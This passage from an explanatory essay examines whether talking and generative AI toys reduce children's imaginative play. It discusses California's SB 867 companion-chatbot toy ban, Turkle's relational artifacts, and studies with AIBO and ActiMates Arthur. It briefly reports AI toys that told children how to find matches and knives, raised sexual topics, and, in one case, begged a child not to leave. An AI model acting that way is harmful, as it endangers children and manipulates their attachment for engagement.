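| Next move | The tape determines it | It passes back and forth, and the toy may steer with a question |
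| When the toy stops | The child has all four to herself | The same |

A child with a Teddy Ruxpin only listens while the tape plays. She is no more idle than a child listening to a picture book, and the story stops when the cassette ends, so this may not be the worst case for her imagination, although it looks like it. A generative toy requires her to speak, so she is never only an audience, but it can keep supplying its share of the imagining for as long as she keeps talking.

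The older complaints fit recorded material much better than they fit generative toys. Carlsson-Paige and Levin wrote that interactive toys left children "no room to invent a new variation," which was a fair description of a television show that ran the same way no matter who was shooting at it. A toy that can discuss whether worms are better in soup or in cake leaves plenty of room for invention. The Common Dreams essay contrasts what children imagine their toys saying with "what toy companies programmed them to say," but Curio's Gabbo generates its lines instead of reciting ones the company wrote.

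A better objection to a generative toy is that the child can still invent but no longer has to. With a plain bear, the game stops until the child thinks of what happens next, and this small pressure may be part of what makes pretending good practice. Gabbo can fill that pause itself. The toy may also contradict what the child invents. The Common Dreams essay recounts how Joshua, the three-year-old in the Cambridge study who told Gabbo he was sad, had first asked the toy several times, "Are you sad?" Gabbo eventually replied, "I'm feeling great." The essay treats his question as an attempt to talk about sadness by giving the feeling to the toy. He may only have been curious. But if he was pretending that Gabbo was sad, the toy's cheerful character interfered, whereas he could have made a silent bear as sad as he liked.

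A toy's reply can also give a child an idea she would not have had alone, as another child's remark often does. She might invent a smaller share of each game, but the game might be richer or last longer. The critics seldom consider that a toy could, in principle, supply half of the pretense while the child makes up as much as before.

### Whether anything makes up for the loss

Laurie Honza of the toy maker VTech answered Levin in the same Education Week article. She said the company's electronics added "a magical element to the play" and that its toys helped make up for the time busy parents no longer had. The second point addresses the loss of time with parents rather than the loss of pretending. A talking book may be better than nothing for a child whose mother is at work, but it doesn't replace pretending, which the mother may not have been providing anyway.

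A stronger reply to the critics is that children have time for other play. Most own more than one toy, and a four-year-old who has spent half an hour with Gabbo can spend the next half hour pretending to be a dog. Carlsson-Paige and Levin wrote that interactive toys threatened "the last remaining opportunities for real play," which could be true only of a child with almost nothing else to do. Most parents whom SSRS surveyed in 2025 thought AI toys would reduce traditional play. This gives the critics some support, but the parents were making a prediction, and nobody had measured how their children spent their time.

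Levin's later version of the objection avoids this problem. If a child learns that toys do things for her, she will be more passive with blocks and plain dolls too, so owning plenty of them won't help. This is a bold claim, but researchers could test it by giving talking toys to half of a large group of children for several months, then watching all of them play with the same box of blocks. Education Week mentions no such evidence, only Levin's judgment as a professor who had studied children's play for years.

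Diane Kendall, who edited a newsletter about children's software, suggested judging each electronic toy by whether it is flexible and lets a child be creative. She thought VTech's products ranged "from junk to some very good things." Unlike a ratio of 90 to 10, her test allows for a digital microscope, which does a great deal but still lets the child decide what to look at.

### Is this new?

Jason Yip said that toys now come with an imitation of imagination, and added, "We've never lived through that before." The complaint is not new, since Time had declared make-believe finished by about 1965, and toys that respond are not new either. In one small way, Curio's toys do less than an older toy like the Furby, which reacts to being tickled. Children in the University of Washington study tickled the Curio toys' toes to see whether they would react, and were disappointed when they didn't.

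Older toys, however, could only pass on what someone else had imagined. A writer made up Teddy Ruxpin's adventures, and a book could have delivered them just as well. The forest that girls explored with Hello Barbie on imaginary horses was already in the script. A generative toy can respond to what a child has just said with pretense that nobody wrote, so Yip's remark is right as a statement about toys.

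The objection is less clearly right about what children have already experienced. A father who growls "I don't like soup" for his daughter's bear gives her a toy that makes up its replies, and families have presumably done this for as long as there have been toy animals. Linn talked to children in hospital through a duck puppet. The difference is that a father can see when his daughter wants to do the voice herself, and he soon has to stop to do other things. A generative toy replies without seeing her face, at any hour when it has power and Wi-Fi. Yip did not claim to know what effect this will have, and said researchers don't know what questions children will ask such toys "or how long they'll even want to play" with them.

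### The call for a ban and California's pause

Carlsson-Paige and Levin argued in 1988 that parents were exhausted from fighting over toys and that society should step in and eliminate the interactive ones. American lawmakers did not do so, and Julie, Furby and Hello Barbie all went on sale without being banned for stifling the imagination. California has now taken a partial step with Senate Bill 867, which the governor approved on September 10, 2026.

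GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the full statute, which prohibits anyone from making or selling "any toy that includes a companion chatbot," offering one to a retailer, or possessing one with intent to sell it. The statute defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The prohibition expires on January 1, 2031.

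The text gives no start date. The reported date of January 1, 2027 comes from California's constitution, under which an ordinary statute takes effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day wait. Ninety days from the governor's approval is December 9, so the pause should last exactly four years.

The statute also has no preamble or findings that explain its reasons, and it mentions neither imagination nor safety. The reasons appear in the papers that legislators had before them, and they are overwhelmingly about safety. In a statement printed in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), the bill's author, Steve Padilla, cited a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot, though that chatbot was not in a toy. He also cited toys that had given sexual advice and tips on finding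 knives and matches. A press release from his office called the products "dangerous and untested technology."

Much of this evidence came from the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), the group's testers found that Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, would explain how to light a match and introduced new sexual topics into a conversation the testers had started. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear after the group's report. As in Common Sense Media's tests, adults had chosen the subjects.

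Supporters also raised concerns about companionship. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, warned of manipulation and unhealthy attachment, and the research group's California branch told the Senate committee that toys posing as friends might harm children's ability to form real relationships. In the Assembly committee's account, imaginative play appears only in a letter from the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which listed it among the ways children develop, after trusted adults, peers and caregivers.

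The bill's opponents did not argue about imagination either. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy was too vague, and retailers wanted protection for shops that unknowingly sold a prohibited toy. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argued that the pause only postpones the safety problem, because legislators will still have to decide in 2031 how to regulate the toys. Padilla said the delay was needed to write those rules. The Senate approved the final version 39 to 0.

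The bill's age limits fit its safety grounds. A draft printed on December 31, 2025 covered toys for children 12 or under (California Legislature, 2025). Later versions raised the limit to under 18, and the final one lowered it to under 16. Pretend play peaks much earlier, so a law meant to protect it would have little need to cover fifteen-year-olds.

The definition of a companion chatbot also leaves out much of what the critics of 1988 and 2000 disliked, because the ban depends on whether a toy can sustain a relationship with a child, not on how much of the pretending it does. A bear that plays taped stories all afternoon remains legal, as do a rattle that moos and a gun that shoots at the television. A generative toy that forgot each conversation and made no attempt at friendship might also be legal, depending on how courts read the relationship requirement, even though it could still supply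 the voice, the character, the story and the next move.

The Assembly committee's analysis explains why legislators acted now and not in 2015 by contrasting Hello Barbie's prewritten lines with generated replies, which may draw on internet text unsuitable for small children. The change from prewritten to generated lines weakened the objection that toys leave children no room to invent, but it also created most of the case for the law.

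Anyone injured by a prohibited toy can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family could perhaps prove that a toy had told their son where to find matches, but it would be much harder to prove that he had stopped making up voices for his bear. Better safeguards might satisfy California by 2031, but they would not answer Barthes's or Linn's objection, because a toy that never mentions matches can still decide what the bear likes instead of leaving the child to imagine it.

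## The claim that children relate to responsive toys instead of projecting onto them

A child who decides what her bear likes is projecting, which means she makes up the toy's thoughts, feelings and words. Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers at MIT since the late 1970s, thinks that when a toy seems to have needs of its own, children instead relate to it much as they would to a pet or a baby. If she is right, a child with such a toy may no longer be pretending at all, which is a larger change than the toy taking over some of the pretending.

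### Is Merlin alive?

For *The Second Self* (1984), Turkle watched and questioned more than 200 children aged four to fourteen as they used computers and computer toys. At a beach, seven-year-old Robert was playing tic-tac-toe against Merlin, a small electronic game that played almost perfectly. Its program occasionally made mistakes, so a trick that beat it once would usually fail the next time. When Robert repeated a winning trick and got only a draw, he threw Merlin into the sand and called it a cheater. "And if you cheat you're alive," he said. His friends disagreed. Greg, who was eight, said that someone had taught Merlin to play but that it didn't know whether it won or lost, and six-year-old Jenny added that "knowing is part of cheating."

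In the 1920s, Piaget found that children judge whether something is alive mainly by how it moves. A six-year-old may count a rolling stone as alive, while an eight-year-old may count only things that seem to move by themselves, such as clouds. Turkle found that children still reasoned this way about ordinary objects but gave psychological reasons when judging computer toys. Big Trak, a programmable tank, moved more independently than most toys, yet a five-year-old told Turkle it was alive because "it remembers."

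The children's reasoning about cheating also became more psychological with age. The youngest said that Merlin couldn't cheat because it had no hands or no eyes. By about eight, most judged it by what it did, and by eleven they all asked whether it meant to cheat. In a classroom with plenty of computers, children usually said the machines were "sort of" alive, often because they could think but not feel.

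In these years, Turkle often compared computers to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own concerns in an inkblot. Lucy, a five-year-old whom the other children at her day care teased, shows what Turkle meant. Her constant companion was Speak & Spell, a talking spelling toy. It had no microphone, so she decided that its speaker was an ear and talked into that. She would ask it what to spell, then scream "Tell me!" and press the button that made it speak. When it gave her words to repeat, she joined in with its commands and praised it: "That's right, you're very good."

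Lucy projected onto the toy even though it had a voice. She imagined that it could hear her and wanted to talk to her, and she made it someone even lower in the group than she was, whom she could boss around. She called it "a little alive," and Turkle thought Lucy wanted it to be.

Other children enjoyed testing how much control they had. An early version of Speak & Spell had a bug that prevented anyone from switching it off until it had finished a list of ten words. Laura, six, panicked and pressed every button she could. Paul, seven, took out the batteries, and soon a group of children were taking turns at "killing the Speak and Spell" and bringing it back to life.

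### Toys that ask for something

By 2000 Turkle found the inkblot comparison much less useful. In Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), she wrote that virtual pets and digital dolls "do not so much invite projection as they demand engagement." She called them relational artifacts, meaning objects that present themselves as having feelings or other states of mind and that their makers design to draw people into a relationship. An early example, according to *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007), was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. The first relational artifact to reach American shops was the Tamagotchi, in 1997.

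Turkle explains the change using the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott's idea of the transitional object, such as a small child's teddy bear or rag doll. An infant at first does not experience her mother as separate from herself. The bear helps her move toward relationships with separate people because it feels almost like part of her but is also her first possession that is not her. According to Turkle, the bear could do this because it stayed the same and did nothing, which left the child free to give it meanings. A digital doll, by contrast, may cry or say "Hug me!", and in *Diary* (Turkle, 2006), an essay for the London Review of Books, she wrote that "projection gives way to engagement."

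In 2006 she made a weaker form of this claim, writing that a child's belief that such a doll wants a hug doesn't come "only" from the child's fantasy. Her 2007 paper made a stronger one by dropping "only" and attributing the belief to the doll's behavior instead of the child's fantasy. The weaker version is easier to defend. Chatty Cathy could already say "I hurt myself" in the 1960s, and a girl still had to imagine the injury. The Tamagotchi differed because it kept a record of the child's care and died without it, so a child couldn't ignore its requests and carry on with her own story.

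Turkle and her colleague Jen Audley visited after-school centers around Boston to watch children aged five to ten play with Furbies. They also sent the toys home and asked families to keep diaries. According to the press report *As Robot Pets and Dolls Multiply, Children React in New Ways*, the researchers kept asking whether a Furby was alive and whether it knew the child. Audley said the children often settled on their own answer, that it was alive "in a Furby kind of way."

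In one study, Turkle gave Furbies to 30 elementary school children to take home. Most grew attached to their Furby and believed they had taught it English, although the English was already in its memory. When the Furbies began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured."

The children's reasons for calling a toy alive had changed too. Turkle (2004) recalled that children in the early 1990s used a jumble of theories, but by the end of the decade they talked about feelings. A five-year-old thought her Furby was alive "because it might want to hug me." *Connected play* (Athavale, 2015) quotes Turkle's 2011 book *Alone Together*, where she writes that even Tamagotchis and Furbies made aliveness a matter of "an object's seeming potential for mutual affection." According to a review of *Alone Together* in American Scientist, she also studied Sony's robot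 dog AIBO and My Real Baby, a robotic doll from 2000, and found that the robots' unpredictable responses led children to theorize about whether they were real or fake.

Some of Turkle's own examples suggest that projection continues. In a 2007 paper, she described Andy, a 74-year-old in a nursing home who kept a My Real Baby and thought it looked like his ex-wife because of "something in the eyes." He was reading his own life into the doll's face, as people do with an inkblot. Turkle acknowledges in the same paper that people act out "both halves" of their relationship with a robot, projecting the robot's side as well as their own. A Furby may ask for food, but the child decides whether it is just hungry or has been lonely all day.

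### What Turkle thinks is lost

Turkle worries more about love than about pretend play. A relational artifact leads people to hope that it will care about them in return, and it can't. She grants that relationships with such machines may be compelling and perhaps educational, but she thinks they don't teach people about empathy, ambivalence and "life lived in shades of grey." She asks what the word "loving" will come to mean, rather than whether children will love robots more than their pets or parents.

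Turkle's answer to the objection that a teddy bear doesn't care about anyone either is that children have always treated bears as if they were people, knowing that they weren't. When she first saw students confiding in ELIZA, she thought they were treating the program the same way, so she wasn't worried. With relational artifacts, she wrote in 2006, "very little" seems to be experienced "as if." By then she also suspected that she had underestimated ELIZA, and a year later she suggested that the students may not have been pretending and were simply happy to talk to a machine.

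If children do stop pretending with these toys, they may lose a way to work through upsetting experiences, as well as a clear idea of love. In Vygotsky's example, a girl who has just cried at the doctor's pushes a spoon into her doll's mouth. The doll can be the patient because it does nothing on its own. If a Furby asks to be fed at that moment, the girl has to respond to its request, and she may never act out her visit to the doctor.

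Turkle's outlook changed. *Friendship Does Not Compute*, in The New Atlantis, describes her as an optimist who came to tell a cautionary tale, and quotes her as saying she was "full of hope and optimism" when she wrote *The Second Self*. This change makes her early and late findings harder to compare. For example, Lucy, a lonely child whose constant companion was a machine, could have appeared in *Alone Together* as a warning. Another critic, in The Society Pages, objects that Turkle never systematically defines intimacy or authenticity, though her case rests on both. Without a definition, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a child's friendship with a Furby was inauthentic in a way that her friendship with a teddy bear was not.

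Turkle's fieldwork is good evidence of what children say about these toys, but she reports no comparison with children who took home an ordinary stuffed animal. Those children might also have refused a replacement, since an identical new bear often doesn't comfort a child who has lost the old one.

### AIBO and a stuffed dog called Shanti

Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman of the University of Washington made this kind of comparison in 2001 and 2002. *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, a 2004 conference report by Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, describes how 80 children played with an AIBO and with a plush dog, which the researchers called Shanti. Both dogs were black and about the same size. Half of the children were 34 to 50 months old and half were 58 to 74 months old, with equal numbers of boys and girls. The team published a longer article under the same title in 2006.

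Each child met both dogs in a session of about 45 minutes. The researchers varied which dog came first so that tiredness or boredom would not always affect responses to the same dog. The child played freely with each dog for two or three minutes, then kept playing while an interviewer asked questions such as "Can AIBO feel happy?" and "Can AIBO be your friend?" The researchers filmed the sessions and sorted the children's behavior into six categories. A second person recoded 17.5 percent of the data, and the agreement was good (kappa was .76 for behavior, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

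| What the child did | With AIBO | With the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get a response, such as putting down a ball and saying "Kick it!" | 683 | 180 |
| Showed affection, such as petting or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Explored the dog, such as inspecting its body | 221 | 150 |
| Showed apprehension, such as startling or backing away | 143 | 1 |
| Mistreated the dog, such as hitting or throwing it | 39 | 184 |
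| Animated the dog, such as making its sounds or moving it along | 20 | 207 |

Only the amounts of affection were comparable. The differences in the other five categories were statistically significant in a test that compared each child's behavior toward the two dogs. Kahn and colleagues give totals slightly below the sums of these categories, and in one place they put the attempts to get a response from AIBO at 668, but neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the comparison.

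The last row bears most directly on projection. The researchers counted a child as animating a dog when she brought it to life herself. In their example, a child throws a toy, says "Go get it!", then picks up the stuffed dog and hops it toward the toy. She supplies the dog's movement, and other children supplied its voice by barking for it. Children animated the stuffed dog about ten times as often as AIBO. Animation made up about a fifth of their actions with the stuffed dog, but only about one in seventy with the robot. Nearly half of their actions with AIBO were attempts to get it to respond.

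While the study was still running, Friedman said in the University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002) that children tend to have "a rich fantasy life" with a stuffed animal, whereas AIBO's social cues could confuse the boundary between real and imaginary. The researchers had noticed that children tossed, squished and sat on stuffed animals but tended to pet AIBO gently behind the ears, as they would a real dog.

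These figures are the best support for Turkle's claim, but they measure only the visible part of projection. AIBO could walk by itself, so a child had less reason to carry it across the room. If she silently imagined that it was walking home to its mother, the researchers could not count that. The mistreatment figures are ambiguous too. A child who swings a stuffed dog overhead and thumps it on the floor might be abusing it or pretending that it is a flying superhero. The 180 attempts to get a response from the stuffed dog also show that children don't need a robot to address a toy as though it could answer.

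A single session can't show how children play with a robot dog once it is familiar. Most of the children had presumably handled plenty of stuffed animals, while AIBO was strange enough to make them explore more and flinch far more often. A nervous child is unlikely to pretend to bark for a robot. After three weeks, some of the children might have invented a name, a family and a secret job for AIBO, or they might have stopped playing with it. A single session also can't show whether a robot dog would change how they played with their other toys.

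### A friend in play

In the interviews, the children talked about the two dogs in much the same way. Averaged over the questions on each subject, about a quarter said AIBO was alive and a fifth said the stuffed dog was. About two-thirds said that each dog had mental states such as feelings or intentions. Roughly three-quarters accepted AIBO as a possible friend or companion, and 82 percent accepted the stuffed dog as one.

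One explanation is that the children were pretending with both dogs. Kahn and colleagues considered this but thought the behavior counted against it, arguing that a child who flinched when AIBO stood up believed it could be a threat. A flinch is weak evidence of that belief, since a jack-in-the-box can startle an adult who knows what is inside. The same answer may also have meant different things for the two dogs. A child who said that the stuffed dog would fetch a toy knew she would have to carry the dog to the toy, but she could reasonably expect AIBO to go by itself.

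The answers do show that many children don't think a friend has to be alive. This supports a common reply to Turkle that a child can treat a toy as a friend in play while knowing that it is a machine. The nine-year-old who told Turkle that her Furby was alive immediately added that it was not "an animal kind of alive."

Turkle's work with Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, can also support this reply. In 2001 she and her colleagues introduced children aged five to thirteen to the robot, which could follow and imitate people's movements. One of its arms was broken, and the children tried to comfort it. Cog's main developer then spent about half an hour showing each of 30 children how it worked, including the instructions scrolling down a computer screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again.

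Turkle concludes that the children's desire for Cog's affection overcame what they had just learned. But the children may have understood the explanation and still preferred to play as if the robot had a sore arm, much as the audience at a puppet show goes along with the story while seeing the puppeteer's arm.

The reply works less well for the Furby owners who believed they had taught their toy English. They had a false belief, which the toy's makers had encouraged, and weren't pretending to teach it. Children who pretend can also usually stop when they like, whereas a girl who stopped looking after her Tamagotchi came back to find it dead. So whether a child is pretending with a responsive toy depends partly on what she believes it can do and partly on whether she can stop without a penalty.

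Kahn and colleagues suggest that "alive or not alive" may be the wrong question. They point out that people don't ask whether an orange object is red or yellow, because there is a word for orange. Children may need a new category for machines that move and respond by themselves, and "a Furby kind of alive" seems to be an attempt to name one.

Children also have to work out what happens to the things they say to conversational toys. When McReynolds and colleagues asked the nine children who had tried Hello Barbie and the Dino whether they would tell the toy a secret, four said no, three said maybe and two said yes. Most didn't think their parents could hear what they told the toy unless the parents were nearby. One six-year-old boy believed the toy could remember what he said, and was willing to tell it a secret. He said "That's pretty scary" after his mother explained that everything he shared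 with Barbie would end up on the computer, where they could talk about it.

The boy confided in the doll as he might safely have confided in a teddy bear. He didn't realize that other people might be listening, but he may still have known that Barbie was a doll. Another boy, aged seven and a half, expected the Dino to work like Siri and was frustrated when it couldn't answer questions such as how many times the Seattle Mariners had won the World Series. Five of the nine parents also compared the toys to voice assistants. The study included few children, all from the Seattle area, and all of them played with the Dino before Barbie. It can therefore show only that children of similar ages may understand the same sort of toy in quite different ways.

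Children still have to guess how generative toys will respond, and they tickled Curio's toys to see what would happen. Fairplay cites research in which children were likely to treat connected toys like people, and another study in which young children attributed human qualities to such devices and became attached to them. Neither finding rules out that the children were pretending, because a child who pours tea for a teddy bear also treats it like a person.

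### The worry about one-sided attachment

Current critics worry less about whether children think a toy is alive than about how befriending it affects them. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, argues in *The Hidden Danger Inside AI Toys for Kids* (Time, 2025) that young children's brains develop through warm, responsive exchanges, which help a baby form up to a million neural connections a second. Until now only people could provide these exchanges, but AI companions imitate them. A small child may therefore form her first ideas about relationships by interacting with something that is incapable of having one.

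Suskind cites early studies in which infants as young as six months responded to robots much as they did to humans, and others in which children attached feelings to social robots and treated them as companions. These findings suggest that a machine can trigger a child's social responses, as Kahn and colleagues also saw with AIBO, but they don't show that the attachment does harm. The figure of a million connections applies to babies, whereas Curio's toys are for children aged three and over. Suskind acknowledges that rigorous studies of cause and effect take years, but argues that parents shouldn't wait for them. Suskind, who fits children with cochlear implants, thinks AI could help families if it supports human contact instead of replacing it.

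Suskind's most specific claim is that children need some friction. Parents misunderstand their children and then put things right, and she thinks children learn resilience and control of their emotions from this. Turkle raised a similar worry in 2006, drawing on the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut's description of people who use another person as a spare part for themselves and expect that person to be always in tune with them. A machine might satisfy this expectation, which other people always disappoint.

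Today's generative toys often disappoint children because they mishear them and change the subject, but they lack the second half of Suskind's process. A father who cheerfully suggests a game to a sad child will probably see her face and try again. Gabbo can't see, so it had no way to detect that it had misheard Joshua's "I'm sad."

Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* links the worry to research on parasocial attachment, the one-sided bonds that children form with characters in the media. It argues that the risk is greater with an AI toy whose design strengthens the bond, and that a toy that always complies is poor preparation for a classroom of three- and four-year-olds. The comparison with television characters is only partly apt, because the child's affection is one-sided in both cases but an AI toy answers her and may remember what she said, which a character on a screen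 can't do.

Athavale, who makes digital products for children, thinks this responsiveness is the real danger. She doesn't expect smart toys to damage children's imaginations, but she thinks a toy that satisfies a child's need for approval might give the child less reason to seek out other people. Television could not satisfy that need because it gave children no feedback. Turkle, quoted by Fairplay, goes further and says that children form relationships with connected devices "at the expense of real relationships with people." To test this, researchers would have to record how much time children spend with friends and family before and after getting such a toy. Neither Turkle's interviews nor the AIBO sessions measured this.

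A child's love for a plain teddy bear is also one-sided, so one-sidedness can't be the whole problem with AI toys. The child controls both sides of her friendship with the bear, whereas a company controls the AI toy's side and may profit from keeping her playing. Turkle observed that people become attached to machines they have to look after, and called nurturing a "killer app." A robot that begs a child not to leave, as Senator Blackburn's Miko did, relies on the same tendency.

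Brookings describes the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would bar AI companies from providing companions to minors and require AI systems to disclose that they are not human. Turkle's experience with Cog suggests that disclosure alone would change little, because the children had seen far more than a disclosure would tell them and still went straight back to playing with the robot.

Another danger, according to Brookings, is that such a friend could disappear overnight if the Wi-Fi fails or the company closes. This happened to owners of CogniToys' Dino when Elemental Path shut down its servers. Such a shutdown would also be a good test of Turkle's claim. A child who had been projecting onto her toy could start doing its voice herself and keep playing much as before, whereas a child who had only been engaging with it would be left with a stuffed animal she had never had to imagine anything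 about.

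## The view that children bend any toy to their own play

In the early 2000s, researchers lent British children a large talking aardvark, and some preferred to play with it switched off. They took it to the dinner table or made a bed for it next to their own. A number of scholars who study play would have expected this, because they think a toy's design only suggests a kind of play, which the child is free to ignore. If they are right, makers and critics are both wrong to assume that what a toy does determines what a child does with it.

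### The plans of the playful imagination

Brian Sutton-Smith is the scholar most closely associated with this view. In *Toys as culture* (1986), he drew on history, anthropology, psychology and players' own accounts to ask whether toys affect children's growth or are trivial objects. He held that "the plans of the playful imagination dominate the objects or the toys".

Suppose a girl wants to play restaurant and the only toy within reach is a Furby. She makes it a customer, and its complaints of hunger fit the game, since customers are supposed to be hungry. If she wants to play hospital the next day, the same complaints can be symptoms. Tiger's engineers programmed the complaints without planning for either game.

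Sutton-Smith also applied this reasoning to war toys. According to *Toys as Media*, he pointed out that a toy soldier refers both to real killing and to an imaginary world, where the player uses it to express his own conflicts and ideas. Adults who ban toy soldiers from a kindergarten may be reacting only to the real killing. But the same article cites an experiment in which children told less creative stories after watching a television program linked to a toy, and the plans a child imposes on a toy can themselves come from a cartoon.

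Most parents have seen everyday evidence for this view. The Association for Psychological Science's *Toy Stories* mentions children who find the cardboard box more fascinating than the expensive toy inside it. It also quotes the anthropologist Jean-Pierre Rossie, who described children in North Africa and the Sahara as "masters in the re-utilization of waste material." The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff says that manufacturers can catch a child's attention with lights and buzzes, but that children really want the pots and telephones their parents use. This evidence shows that children can play very well without a toy's special features, but not that the features make no difference when a child has them. For example, a girl who makes a doll out of rags might still pretend less with a doll that talks.

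Sutton-Smith distrusted much of the research that might settle the question. He complained of its "thinly disguised rationalistic and moralistic concern" with how parents bring children to higher levels of complexity. He thought some play is just fun. His criticism fairly applies to anyone who judges a talking bear only by its effect on school readiness, though a toy could also make play less fun.

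Sutton-Smith did think that toys mattered. In *The Child at Play*, he wrote that American children once played in fields and streets with equipment they had mostly made themselves, whereas modern children spend more and more of their lives alone with their toys. He called this "a situation inconceivable several centuries ago." On this account, a toy's main effect may be that the child is by herself, whether the toy is a plain bear or Gabbo. He was also willing to revise his theories. In *Play Theory* (2008), he reviewed three that he had developed in turn and admitted that he had believed "time and again" that he had found the meaning of play.

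### Goldstein and Marsh on technology

The psychologist Jeffrey Goldstein, who founded the International Toy Research Association with Sutton-Smith and a third colleague, made this argument about electronic toys. In *Play in Children's Development, Health and Well-being*, Goldstein (2012) wrote that the most striking thing about high-tech toys is that "the technology does not in itself drive play." He argued that children overlook much of what such toys can do and play with them in traditional ways, just as adults learn only the few functions of a computer program they need. He added that new kinds of toys tend to join the old ones in a child's room rather than replace them.

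Goldstein, who chaired Britain's National Toy Council, wrote this review at the invitation of Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association. His conclusion helps toy makers answer critics who say that microchips stifle the imagination. It helps their advertising less, because a company that charges extra for a toy's electronics would not want parents to hear that children ignore those features.

But the review applies the argument unevenly. It says children bypass the technology, but also that talking toys in preschools have improved children's speech, vocabulary and pre-reading skills. Both can be true only if children use the electronics at some times and ignore them at others, or if some toys are harder to ignore. Goldstein acknowledged that there was little research on whether smart toys improve children's cognitive or social skills. He wrote that a toy's effect depends on how the child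 uses it, what people say while she uses it, and how much pretending it generates. This claim is weaker than the claim that technology doesn't drive play, and easier to defend.

In a separate encyclopedia article, *Technology & Play*, Goldstein wrote that portable and connected devices, including toys with voice recognition, have "forever changed the landscape of play". He thought that players who can shape their games also shape the effects that play has on them. Jackie Marsh, who led a large study of technology and play in Britain and South Africa, starts from a similar position. *Children, Technology and Play* (2020) summarizes the study, which the LEGO Foundation published and helped to carry out. The foundation's full report says that children's growing access to digital technology from birth is "inevitably impacting upon the play landscape". Goldstein and Marsh both think that technology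 changes play, but they disagree with the critics about how much of the change the child controls.

### Arthur and D.W.

Lydia Plowman and Rosemary Luckin studied what children did with a talking toy over several days, whereas critics and makers had mostly just made predictions. They led an 18-month project called CACHET (Computers and Children's Electronic Toys). Two British research councils funded it under a program that ran in 2001 and 2002, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Exploring and mapping interactivity with digital toy technology*. Plowman (2004) observed that concerns about such toys had come mainly from lobbyists rather than academic research.

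The toys were Microsoft's ActiMates versions of Arthur and his sister D.W., aardvarks from Marc Brown's children's books and the cartoon series based on them. Each was a soft toy 60 centimeters tall with motors, sensors and a vocabulary of about 4,000 words, but it could not understand speech. It asked a question when a child squeezed its hand and suggested a game when she squeezed its toe. The games included saying the alphabet backward and squeezing the toy's hand again when she thought ten seconds had passed.

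The toy could also work with a computer through a plug-in radio transmitter, which raised its vocabulary to 10,000 words and let it comment while the child played language and number games on the screen. The child could squeeze the toy's ear for a hint. It was marketed on the box as an "interactive learning partner." When the toy was absent, an animated Arthur or D.W. on the screen gave the same hints, so the researchers could compare a soft toy with an on-screen character that gave identical help.

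| Setting | Children | Average age | How the children used the toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 12 | 6 years 2 months | Kept the toy and software on loan, with three visits from researchers over about two weeks |
| After-school clubs | 22 | 5 years 5 months | Played alone or in pairs, with researchers in the background |
| A reception class, the first year of school | 32 | 4 years 7 months | Played in more controlled sessions, which the researchers filmed from two sources |

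Children at first looked to the people around them for help. They often missed unrequested hints from the toy or the screen, and sometimes misinterpreted the ones they did notice. Once an adult or another child had prompted them, they became good at getting hints by squeezing the toy, and they recognized that some were of little use. In *Children's interactions with interactive toy technology*, Luckin, Connolly and colleagues (2003) agreed, calling the toys' range of help inadequate and even inappropriate. But when a task required help and the toy offered suitable help, children sought and used it.

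Children successfully acted on hints significantly more often with the soft toy than with the animated character alone, although they ignored or refused help about equally often. They also talked more with each other and with the researcher. Some of the benefit may have come from other people, since adults were actively prompting the children to use the toy. Still, the hints were the same in both conditions, so the physical toy changed what children did with them, which counts against the view that a toy's form hardly matters.

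### Playing with Arthur switched off

Away from the computer, most children came to find Arthur's talking monotonous or irritating and eventually switched it off. They enjoyed the feel of the toy more than its interactive functions. Plowman and Luckin thought the speech could get in the way of longer role play, because it gave only an illusion of a two-way exchange and was too limited to suggest a real personality.

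Microsoft designed Arthur as a learning partner, but the child who wanted it as a dinner guest, switched off, gave it a role the company had not planned. With the power off, she could supply the toy's voice, character, story and next move herself, although the researchers did not report whether children spoke for the toy once it was quiet.

This finding supports Sutton-Smith and Goldstein, because the children got rid of what they didn't want and kept playing. But it also supports the critics' complaint that a talking toy interferes with pretending, since some children preferred the toy without its voice. The children could bend Arthur to their own play partly because Arthur had an off switch and did nothing to discourage them from using it.

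Some children gave the toy a much smaller role than its makers intended. The researchers gave half of the families the toy first and the software about a week later, and gave the other half the software first. Children who already had the software tended to treat the toy as an accessory to it and seldom played with the toy away from the computer, if they played with it at all. Some set it on the table beside the screen, although the transmitter worked from four meters away. The order in which adults introduced the toy and the software affected how children used Arthur, so the toy's role was not simply the child's own choice.

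Many parents found the toys scary at first or feared that they would stifle imaginative play. By the end of the loan, half the parents saw some educational value in the toys and said they would buy one if the price were reasonable. The researchers found no evidence that the toys helped or harmed children's ability to create their own imaginative play.

This last result is easy to overstate. Twelve families took part in the home study, and none received an Arthur without batteries for comparison. If a talking toy noticeably reduced pretending in one child out of ten, a random group of twelve would include no such child about 28 percent of the time. The children at home were also about six on average, well past the peak age for pretending. Parents reported that younger children were much more interested in the toys, and some younger children thought that Arthur had feelings and could think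 by himself. Critics worry most about these younger children. The children in the reception class were closer to their age, but the researchers mainly watched how they used the hints.

### When the toy stops being new

Children at home spent about 45 minutes a day with the toy or its software at first and less than 15 by the end of the loan. Interest in the toy faded faster than interest in the software. This novelty effect gives skeptics a reason to doubt both the promises and the fears about smart toys.

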